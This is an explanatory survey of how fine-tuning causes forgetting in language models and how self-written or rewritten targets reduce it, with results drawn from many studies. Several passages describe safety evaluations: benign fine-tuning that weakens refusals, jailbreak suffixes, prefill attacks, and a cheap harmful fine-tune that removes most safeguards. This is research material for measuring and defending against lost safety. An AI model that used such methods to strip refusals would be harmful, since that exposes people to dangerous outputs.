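# Self-distillation and rewriting training targets to limit forgetting in language models

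## Forgetting during fine-tuning and the idea of self-written targets

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, usually to make it better at one task, such as solving school mathematics problems or calling software tools. This often damages unrelated abilities. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, a model may write worse code or comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Some remedies change the text that the model learns from. The model writes or rewrites the answers itself, or a copy of it that has seen the answer corrects its attempts, so that training moves it less far from the way it already writes.

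"Base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning under discussion. In most of the experiments, that model has already been trained to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and it could forget these behaviors during fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning optimises

A language model turns a piece of text into a probability distribution over the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To produce an answer, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of one factor per token:

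$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x,\,y_{<n})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make fixed answers, called targets, more probable given their prompts. It minimises the target's negative log-probability, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model already assigns a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to this sum, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the change to the weights comes from such low-probability tokens.

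The fine-tuning loss depends only on the examples in the dataset. If these are arithmetic problems, the loss doesn't reward working code or polite refusals, so the model keeps those abilities only if the weight updates happen not to disrupt them. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction built from pairs of narrow matrices. This needs fewer computing resources and tends to reduce forgetting, but does not stop it.

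Perplexity is the usual measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) gives the standard definition, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x,\,y_{<n})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with complete certainty, and a perplexity of 4 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely options.

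Two correct answers can score very differently on this scale. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. The problem asks for the sum of the reciprocals of the roots of $5x^2+3x+4$. The human solution names the roots $a$ and $b$, rewrites the sum as $(a+b)/ab$, and reads $a+b$ and $ab$ off the coefficients. The solution from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, names the roots $r_1$ and $r_2$, cites Vieta's formulas for their sum and product, and does the same division. Both arrive at $-3/4$, but the human solution contains many more tokens to which Llama had assigned a probability of 0.4 or less.

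Over the whole MATH training set, Wu and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 2.45 for the human solutions and 1.34 for Llama's own. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the figures were 4.83 and 1.16. These gaps compound over the length of an answer, so a 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-13}$ at perplexity 1.34 and about $10^{-39}$ at 2.45. Part of the difference arises because the researchers sampled Llama's answers at a setting that favours likely tokens.

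That comparison does not quite isolate style, since the two solutions order their steps differently. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) came closer to isolating it in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its own answer, keeping the meaning constant, and sorted the versions by perplexity under Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model they meant to train. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the low-perplexity versions averaged 2.20 and the high-perplexity versions 5.58. Mistral reached 60.0% accuracy after training on the low-perplexity versions and 54.7% after training on the others. On commonsense questions, the advantage shrank to two points.

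### Divergence and distillation

Perplexity rates a text. To say how far a whole model has moved, one needs a distance between distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{c}P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its value depends on their order. Suppose model $P$ opens half its answers with "First" and half with "Let", while model $Q$ opens 99% with "First" and 1% with "Let". Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 1.61 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.64. If $Q$ never used "Let", $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ would be infinite and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ would be 0.69.

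The asymmetry matters in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) describe the two options in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\|\text{student})$, averages over the teacher's text and penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student learns to spread its probability over all of it. Minimising forward KL amounts to SFT on text sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\|\text{teacher})$, averages over the student's text and penalises the student for writing text that the teacher is unlikely to produce, but it doesn't directly penalise the student for leaving out some of the teacher's likely outputs.

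A student trained with reverse KL tends to settle on one good way of answering and drop the others. Jin and colleagues found that a student distilled this way from Qwen3-8B was markedly uncertain at 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 18.5% for the teacher. The student was much smaller than the teacher, so reverse KL may not account for the whole difference.

A separate choice is whose text to train on. On-policy training uses text sampled from the model as it currently is. Off-policy training uses any other text, including text the same model wrote before its weights changed. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, explain why this matters. A student that trains only on finished model answers never learns to continue from its own mistakes, but it has to do so in use, where one bad token early on can spoil the rest of the answer. In their on-policy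 method, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Self-distillation uses the same method without a larger teacher. The model learns to match its own outputs or those of an earlier copy, usually a copy with extra information in its prompt.

### Measuring what a model lost

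The simplest test of forgetting is to run the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on MagiCoder, a dataset of programming tasks. The model's score on a separate coding test rose from 13.4 to 18.9, but its score fell from 29.4 to 23.2 on GSM8K and from 19.6 to 3.6 on OpenFunctions, a test of calling software tools.

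Researchers often summarize such results with one number, backward transfer. Wu and colleagues calculate it as the average relative change over the tasks that the model did not train on. For the MagiCoder run, it is about −51%. Most of that comes from OpenFunctions, where the base model already scored low, so a drop of a few points can make the figure look dramatic.

Averages also conceal losses. A model that forgets ten facts and picks up ten others keeps its score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count individual questions that go from right to wrong, and subtract the number that lucky guessing would produce. For questions with $k$ options that number is

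$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, 3% of the questions should flip from right to wrong by luck alone. Applying this to almost 30 pairs of models before and after training, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines, well below what the research literature on sequential training had led them to expect. That is a useful corrective. The steep losses in small fine-tuning experiments are real, but they are not what happens every time somebody trains a model.

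Evaluators measure safety separately, by sending the model harmful requests and reporting either how many it refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that draw an unsafe reply. Yang and colleagues used a list of harmful instructions and searched the replies for stock refusal phrases. Llama-2-7b-chat gave safe replies to 99.8% of the instructions before fine-tuning and 82.1% after SFT on GSM8K. When the researchers appended text designed to defeat refusals, the rate of safe replies fell from 88.9% before fine-tuning to 54.8% after. Phrase matching is crude because it checks only a reply's wording, and other teams have a second model judge the content.

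Researchers commonly measure general helpfulness with a win rate. AlpacaEval reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to 805 varied instructions over those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. After SFT on GSM8K, Llama's win rate dropped from 66.0% to 23.4%. After SFT on MagiCoder, it rose to 76.5%, even though the same run severely damaged the model's tool calling. The judge's choices may well depend partly on the style of the answers, which fine-tuning changes easily, so a fall in win rate is weaker evidence of a lost ability than a fall on problems with checkable solutions.

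### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Forgetting became a safety concern in 2023 with the findings of Qi, Zeng and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly. Both datasets are ordinary collections of instructions with helpful answers, and neither is meant to make a model misbehave. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's.

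The researchers trained each model for one pass over the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They used the same system prompt both times. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

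| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. But unlike an attacker, a company that fine-tunes a customer-service model on clean data has no reason to suspect that the model's refusals have weakened.

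Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally produced more harmful replies, while additional passes over the data did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. When they added 250 of these to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

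The effect persists in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training only on GSM8K. The fine-tuned models seem to refuse harmful requests less often while still recognizing them as harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simple readout of the internal activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 fine-tuned models tested. "Forgetting" therefore describes a change in behaviour, and the underlying knowledge may be intact.

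Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes without deciding between them. One was ordinary forgetting. The other was a conflict between aims, since a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer trains the model to comply, which works against refusal. Rewording the answers might fix the first problem, but it would still train the model to comply with every request in the dataset.

### Earlier uses of a model's own outputs

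Training a network on its own outputs to preserve its abilities predates chat models. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) taught an image classifier new categories without using the original training images. They first ran the old network on the new images and recorded the probabilities it assigned to its old labels. They then trained the network by minimising two losses together, one for predicting the new labels correctly and one for keeping the old-label probabilities close to the recorded values.

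They tested it on a network that classified ImageNet photographs with 57.0% accuracy and then had to learn to classify bird species. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ImageNet accuracy to 50.9%, while the new method reduced it to 54.7% and did slightly better on the birds. Constraining the outputs also worked better than constraining the weights, presumably because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in output. However, the method protects only the old behaviour that the new inputs trigger. When the new task was classifying handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, ImageNet accuracy fell by about seven points even with the method.

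Context distillation came from a different need. A long prompt can improve a model's behaviour, but it takes up space and computation every time. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), trained the effect of such a prompt into the weights. Their prompt $C$ consisted of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they minimised

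$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model with the prompt and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, without it. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have taught something else. A model that reads the numbers 1 to 63 will continue with 64, but a model fine-tuned on that list has only learned that such lists are common. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests, although human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

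Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the technique to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. In one experiment, the teacher was given full task instructions and scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student, given only the input, scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after. The aim was to add behaviour rather than prevent forgetting, but the setup already includes an informed teacher, a copy of the model whose prompt contains something missing from the student's prompt.

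### The distribution-gap hypothesis

Yang and colleagues proposed that forgetting stems primarily from the gap between the distribution of the training text and that of the model's own text. A human-written target trains the model to do the task and also to imitate another writer's phrasing, layout and order of explanation. This imitation is useless, and on this view it causes much of the forgetting. Targets in the model's own words should then teach the task with less forgetting.

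The idea has an obvious limit. If a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own current output, it learns nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

When a model trains on its own sampled answers, the upward pushes on those answers cancel out on average because probabilities must sum to one, so new information has to come from another source. In target rewriting, which Yang and colleagues named SDFT, it comes from a reference answer that the base model restates in its own words. In on-policy self-distillation, it comes from an informed teacher that corrects the student's attempts token by token.

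The gap is not the only proposed explanation, at least for the loss of refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several others from earlier work, including a small set of outlier examples in the data, overly aggressive training settings and the curvature of the loss around the base model's weights. The effect of training settings is the hardest to separate from that of the gap, because familiar targets produce a smaller loss, which generally means smaller changes to the weights, and a lower learning rate would also make those changes smaller. A fair test of the hypothesis has to compare familiar targets with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning and show less forgetting for the same amount learned.

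## Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

Target rewriting, in which the base model restates the reference answers, changes the dataset once, before training starts, and leaves the training procedure alone. Yang and colleagues presented the method in August 2024, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, as self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. (Shenfeld and colleagues used the same name in 2026 for a quite different method, in which a teacher corrects the model's attempts during training.)

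### From reference answer to training target

The procedure starts with a prompt template that has slots for the instruction and the original answer. In most of the experiments, its key sentence was "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." The mathematics experiments used a different template, which ends with "Great! Let's think step by step." The model then continues with a worked solution.

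Given a prompt $x$ and its reference answer $y^{*}$, the base model $p_0$ samples a rewrite $\tilde y$:

$$\tilde y\sim p_0(\,\cdot\mid \text{template},\,x,\,y^{*})$$

A program then checks the rewrite. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer from each text and compares the two. If they agree, the rewrite becomes the target $y'$. If they don't, the original answer does:

$$y'=\begin{cases}\tilde y & \text{if } \mathrm{final}(\tilde y)=\mathrm{final}(y^{*})\\[2pt] y^{*} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

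Fine-tuning minimises the usual loss on the chosen text:

$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

The prompt for rewriting includes the reference answer, but the prompt for training does not. The model therefore learns to produce its rewritten answer without the reference. The new material in each example is whatever the model could not have written unaided.

Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. Lisa, Jack and Tommy earn 60 dollars washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the task is to find how much more Lisa earns than Tommy. The reference answer puts each calculation on its own line (30 dollars for Lisa, 15 for Tommy, a difference of 15) and ends with 15. Llama's rewrite opens with "Here is the response:", puts the first two calculations in one sentence, and also ends with 15. Because the final answers match, the rewrite replaces the reference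 answer, and the model is trained to produce it from the question alone.

Suppose Llama had misread the problem and given Tommy half of the whole 60 dollars. Lisa and Tommy would have 30 dollars each, and the rewrite would end with a difference of 0. The correct answer is 15, so the program would discard the rewrite and the model would train on the original lines, with their unfamiliar wording.

A wrong solution can also pass. Tommy's earnings happen to be 15 dollars too, so a rewrite that ended with his earnings would go into the training set even though it answers a different question.

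Arithmetic is still the favourable case, because there is a final answer to compare. One of the printed examples from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers, is about taking slices of a list in Python. Llama's rewrite wrongly describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two elements, when it returns only the second from the end, and `a[1:3:2]` as returning the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only the element at position 1. Neither mistake is in the printed part of the original answer. The method has put errors into the training data here, and Yang and colleagues present the result as an ordinary example of its output.

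The rewrites often change more than the wording. An Alpaca answer that named three types of machine learning in one sentence became a numbered list with several sentences on each. The rewrite of an OpenFunctions answer that was a single function call kept the call and added a section of explanation below it. So the new targets are fuller and chattier than the old ones, which matters when a judge compares the fine-tuned models' answers.

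### Results on Llama-2-7b-chat

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained low-rank adapters of rank 8 on two of the matrices in each attention layer, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate that decayed from $10^{-4}$ to zero. Ordinary SFT and target rewriting shared nearly all of these settings, so within each dataset the two runs differ mainly in their targets.

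The amount of training varied a lot between datasets. For Alpaca, Dolly and MagiCoder, the researchers trained on 2,000 random examples for two epochs, or 500 weight updates. For GSM8K and OpenFunctions, they trained on the whole training set for five epochs. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so that run had roughly 4,700 updates. If training on GSM8K does more damage than training on MagiCoder, this may simply be because it lasted nine times as long.

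In the table, OpenFunctions tests tool calling, GSM8K tests arithmetic, and HumanEval tests writing short Python programs. "Safe" is the share of harmful instructions that the model refused, and "Safe, attacked" is that share when a jailbreak suffix is added. "Win rate" is from AlpacaEval. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Targets | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safe | Safe, attacked | Win rate |
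|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (base model) | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions | original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 98.3 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions | rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| MagiCoder | original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 96.7 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
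| MagiCoder | rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 76.1 |
| Dolly | original | 8.0 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 81.7 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| Dolly | rewritten | 16.1 | 26.3 | 14.6 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 57.5 |

Yang and colleagues report in their introduction that ordinary SFT on OpenFunctions lowered the HumanEval score from 13.4 to 9.8, while rewriting raised it to 15.2. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so those scores correspond to 22, 16 and 25 solved problems, and the differences could easily be luck. When the researchers used a second template, in which they asked the model to "refer to" the reference answer rather than use it as a guide, the score was 13.4, the same as the base model's. The arithmetic scores from the same runs are better evidence, because GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems and the model trained on rewritten targets solved about 100 more of them than the model trained on the originals.

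The largest differences are in the win rate. After training on GSM8K, it was 23.4% with the original targets and 66.7% with the rewritten ones, slightly above the base model's. Much of this gap is probably due to style. GSM8K solutions and OpenFunctions calls are terse, and ordinary SFT on them makes the model terse everywhere, while training on rewritten targets preserves the base model's fuller style of answer.

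Rewriting the targets reduced the damage to safety, but much of it remained. Training on GSM8K cut the safe rate under attack by 34 points with the original targets and by 23 with the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore prevented about a third of the loss, and a similar share when there was no attack. It worked much better on Dolly, where the safe rate under attack fell to 26.5% with the original answers but only to 72.7% with the rewritten ones, so rewriting prevented about three quarters of the loss. The test used around 520 harmful instructions, so neither difference between original and rewritten targets looks like chance.

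Rewriting had the least effect on MagiCoder. The win rate and HumanEval score were slightly lower than with ordinary SFT, though the HumanEval difference amounts to one programming problem. Tool calling still collapsed, with rewriting bringing the score back only to 8.0. One possible reason is that language models wrote MagiCoder's original solutions, so the style may already have been fairly familiar to Llama. If so, the loss of tool calling must come from something other than style, perhaps from training on 2,000 examples in a row whose right answer is a whole program.

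On Dolly, too, training on the original answers gave the better coding result. It raised the HumanEval score to 17.1, compared with 14.6 for the rewritten answers, though the difference is again only a handful of problems.

Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed under either method. Yang and colleagues ran five of these tests, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. After training on OpenFunctions, the fine-tuned model scored within a point of the base model, so rewriting had almost no loss to prevent. These short training runs did damage the model's responses to open-ended requests and some of its skill at multi-step tasks.

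### Full fine-tuning and other models

Three further experiments changed the model or the way of training it.

| Model, training and dataset | Measure | Base model | Original targets | Rewritten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, all weights, GSM8K | New task | 29.4 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| | Safe, attacked | 88.9 | 37.3 | 63.5 |
| | Win rate | 66.0 | 23.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, adapters, GSM8K | New task | 38.1 | 44.1 | 45.6 |
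| | Safe, attacked | 98.9 | 88.3 | 94.4 |
| | Win rate | 86.8 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adapters, OpenFunctions | New task | 41.1 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| | Safe, attacked | 94.8 | 79.8 | 96.2 |
| | Win rate | 75.3 | 79.8 | 82.2 |

After ordinary SFT on GSM8K, the 7B model stayed safe under attack only 37.3% of the time when all its weights were trained, compared with 54.8% when the researchers trained low-rank adapters. With rewritten targets, the figure was similar for both types of training (63.5% and 65.6%). Adapters limit how much a model can change, so results obtained with them probably understate the benefit of rewriting.

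The 13B model kept its refusals better than the 7B model did. But ordinary SFT lowered its tool-calling score from 36.6 to 19.6, and rewriting recovered less than five of those 17 points.

Llama 3 gained little from fine-tuning on OpenFunctions, whether with the original or the rewritten targets. Its scores are consistent with a test of 112 questions, on which the base model got 46 right and the two fine-tuned versions 48 and 49. Its GSM8K score still fell by nearly four points after training on the original targets, and by about two after training on the rewritten ones. Given these figures, a developer might reasonably skip the fine-tuning.

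### Varying the share of rewritten examples

If the distance between the targets and the model's own text causes forgetting, a half-rewritten dataset should cause an intermediate amount of it. Yang and colleagues tested this by varying what they call the mix ratio, the share of training examples that use the rewritten target, from 0 (ordinary SFT) to 1 (only rewritten targets). In a companion experiment, they varied the number of training examples instead.

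The researchers measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved from the base model in its output and its parameters. To measure the shift in output, they gave both models the harmful instructions and compared the replies using three scores. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both replies. The third score is the cosine of the angle between vectors that represent the meaning of each reply. To measure the shift in parameters, they took the distance between the weights before and after training.

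As the mix ratio rose, the replies became more similar to the base model's, the weights changed less, and scores improved on GSM8K, a second arithmetic test, safety and AlpacaEval. Training on more examples had the opposite effect on all of these measures.

A graded response like this is better evidence than a comparison of the two extremes, but it has two weaknesses. First, the output measures use harmful requests, and a refusal shares few words with a compliant answer. A model that starts to comply will therefore show a large output shift whatever the cause, so the measurement itself creates part of the link between output shift and lost safety, though not the link with arithmetic scores. Second, the mix ratio changed the size of the weight update as well as the wording of the targets. A run with the original targets and a learning rate lowered to give the same parameter shift would have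 helped separate the two effects.

In practice the mix ratio rarely reaches 1, because some rewrites fail the check. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the method on 50,000 mathematics problems with a stricter check, in which a second model also judged whether the reasoning was sound. For Llama-3.2-1B, 53% of the rewrites passed, compared with 66% for Llama-3.2-3B and 69% for Mistral-7B. The other examples kept their original targets. These are presumably the harder problems, where the model has the most to learn and the reference answer is likely to be least familiar.

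### Safety under a different judge

Phrase matching may overstate the safety benefit of target rewriting, since a method designed to preserve the base model's phrasing should also preserve its stock refusals, while a refusal in new words would count as unsafe. The attacks were also fixed strings, whereas a real attacker could optimise a new string against each fine-tuned model. With rewritten targets, Llama 3 and the OpenFunctions version of Llama 2 both scored as safer under attack than their base models. There is no obvious reason why training on tool calls would strengthen refusals, and a simpler explanation is that a string tuned in advance becomes less effective once the weights change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used one set of harmful instructions and one kind of attack.

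Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *LookAhead Tuning*, where they compared target rewriting with their own method. They used the same base model, Llama-2-7b-chat, but took the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues and had GPT-4 score the replies. Their attack supplied the first three tokens of a harmful reply and let the model continue.

After training on GSM8K, the safe rate under this attack was 47.0% with the original targets and 61.2% with the rewritten ones, compared with 90.3% for the base model. Without an attack, rewriting made almost no difference (96.7% and 96.1%). The effect was larger with SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with short summaries, where rewriting raised the safe rate from 69.1% to 92.7% without an attack and from 30.6% to 52.7% under attack. The safety benefit therefore also appears with a better judge and a different attack,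 but rewriting only partly prevents the loss of safety.

### What rewriting costs on the new task

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, rewriting usually matched or slightly beat ordinary SFT on the task being taught, but other teams have mostly not found this.

Liu and colleagues measured 42.9% on GSM8K after ordinary SFT and 34.3% after target rewriting, from a starting point of 26.7%. With rewriting, about half of the gain from ordinary SFT was lost on GSM8K and about four fifths on SAMSum. The SAMSum figure needs some care because the score measures word overlap with human summaries. It therefore partly depends on writing like the human summarisers, and rewriting removes that style from the training data.

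Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and updated all the weights. In the next table, "Other tests" is the average over three general exams with the mathematics removed.

| Model and new task | New task: base | Original targets | Rewritten | Other tests: base | Original targets | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 12.4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 27.3 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
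| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 18.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 45.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 10.6 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 40.5 | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, logic | 45.0 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 50.2 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 38.4 |

Ordinary SFT lowered general knowledge scores by five to ten points here, so the stability that Yang and colleagues saw seems to depend on light training. Rewriting prevented between a quarter and two fifths of the loss in every row.

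Rewriting also taught less in every row, and a model that learns less should forget less anyway. A rough way to account for this is to divide the points lost on other tests by the points gained on the new task. For the 3B model on maths, this ratio was 2.7 for ordinary SFT and 5.2 for rewriting. Rewriting had the lower ratio only on logic, the two were equal for Mistral, and ordinary SFT had the lower ratio in the other three rows. The ratio is crude, because forgetting need not grow in proportion to learning. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rewriting method of their own. Still, these results don't show that rewriting causes less forgetting for the same amount learned.

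Wu and colleagues saw a much larger reduction in forgetting. They rewrote the targets in MBPP and MATH and trained adapters on two models. If a rewrite had a wrong final result, they dropped it instead of falling back to the original. Negative numbers in the table are relative losses in per cent.

| Model and new task | Other tasks: original targets | Rewritten | New task: original targets | Rewritten |
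|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 | −3.2 | −21.8 | −4.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 | −14.1 | −22.8 | −28.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 | −5.3 | −2.2 | −9.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 | −1.1 | −17.8 | +4.8 |

Forgetting fell sharply in all four cases. In the new-task columns, however, ordinary SFT made both models worse at the task they were trained on, and rewriting produced an improvement only once. When a training run makes a model worse at its own task, something is wrong with the data or the settings, so outperforming that run is weak evidence that rewriting works.

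Rewriting also affected perplexity unevenly in the same experiments. On MBPP, it lowered the average under Llama 3 from 4.83 to 1.69. On MATH, the average fell only from 2.45 to 2.11, and the variance rose from 0.81 to 9.28, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign of hallucination. Most of the MATH texts may have become more familiar to the model, with a few very high-perplexity rewrites keeping the average up.

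Wang and colleagues offer a reason why rewriting may close less of the gap than its designers hoped. The base model samples each rewrite from $p_0(\cdot\mid \text{template},x,y^{*})$, which conditions on the reference answer, but training scores the rewrite under $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, which conditions only on the question. Text that is likely in the first setting can be unlikely in the second. For example, "Here is the response:" makes sense as a reply to a rewriting instruction but is an unlikely way to start answering a question about Lisa's earnings. Reasoning steps borrowed from the reference answer are a more serious mismatch, because the model may never have taken them on its own. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since the model would learn nothing from a rewrite that was already natural without the reference answer. The stock openings and copied layout are avoidable, and later recipes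 try to remove them.

### An untuned baseline

Yang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both methods, but this does not make the comparison fair. Ordinary SFT may well need a lower learning rate than training on familiar targets does, and they did not search for one.

There is some evidence that this mattered. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K. Target rewriting scored almost the same in both studies (34.4% and 34.3%), but ordinary SFT scored 31.9% in Yang and colleagues' study and 42.9% in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues updated all the weights, with a learning rate five times lower, a batch eight times larger and three passes over the data instead of five. Updating all the weights doesn't explain the eleven-point gap by itself, since Yang and colleagues reached only 34.9% that way. Even together,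 these settings may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams' prompts and answer formats also differed. Still, the advantage on the new task that Yang and colleagues reported for rewriting seems to reflect a weak result for ordinary SFT more than a strong one for rewriting.

The same doubt applies to the forgetting scores. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that lowering the learning rate and batch size removed most of the forgetting from ordinary SFT in several settings, with little loss of performance on the new task. However, the SDFT they compared it with was Shenfeld and colleagues' version.

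## Filtering, masking and replaying training text

Target rewriting shows the base model the reference answer even when the model could have answered the question without help. A developer can interfere less by keeping the model's unaided answers wherever they are correct, training on only part of the reference text, or mixing in extra text that exercises the model's old abilities.

### Keeping answers that are already correct

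The simplest method is to have the base model answer each training question without seeing the reference answer, then use its answer as the target if it is acceptable and the reference if it isn't. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had to answer questions from a supplied document or say that the document did not contain the answer. The task suits the method because the model was already good at answering questions when the document contained the answer, but often made something up when it didn't. Training on references for every question would also retrain the model on the answerable questions it could already handle.

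On MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents, the base model correctly treated 63.5% of questions as answerable or unanswerable. Ordinary SFT raised this to 86.0%, and the mixed targets raised it to 83.4%. But scores on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 16.7% after ordinary SFT and 2.3% with the mixed targets. Training on Natural Questions instead also gave the two methods nearly equal accuracy on the new skill, and benchmark scores fell by 12.7% after ordinary SFT and 2.0% with the mixed targets.

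In most of the rewriting experiments, models that forgot less also learned less. Here the two models had learned about the same amount. However, the result is from 2024 and covers one 7B model, with one learning rate for both methods.

Ordinary SFT also damaged the style of answers. The reference answers in Natural Questions are mostly short phrases. After training on them, when asked what to do if one's income changes, Mistral answered "Recalculate my monthly payment", copying the phrase from the document without changing "my" to "your".

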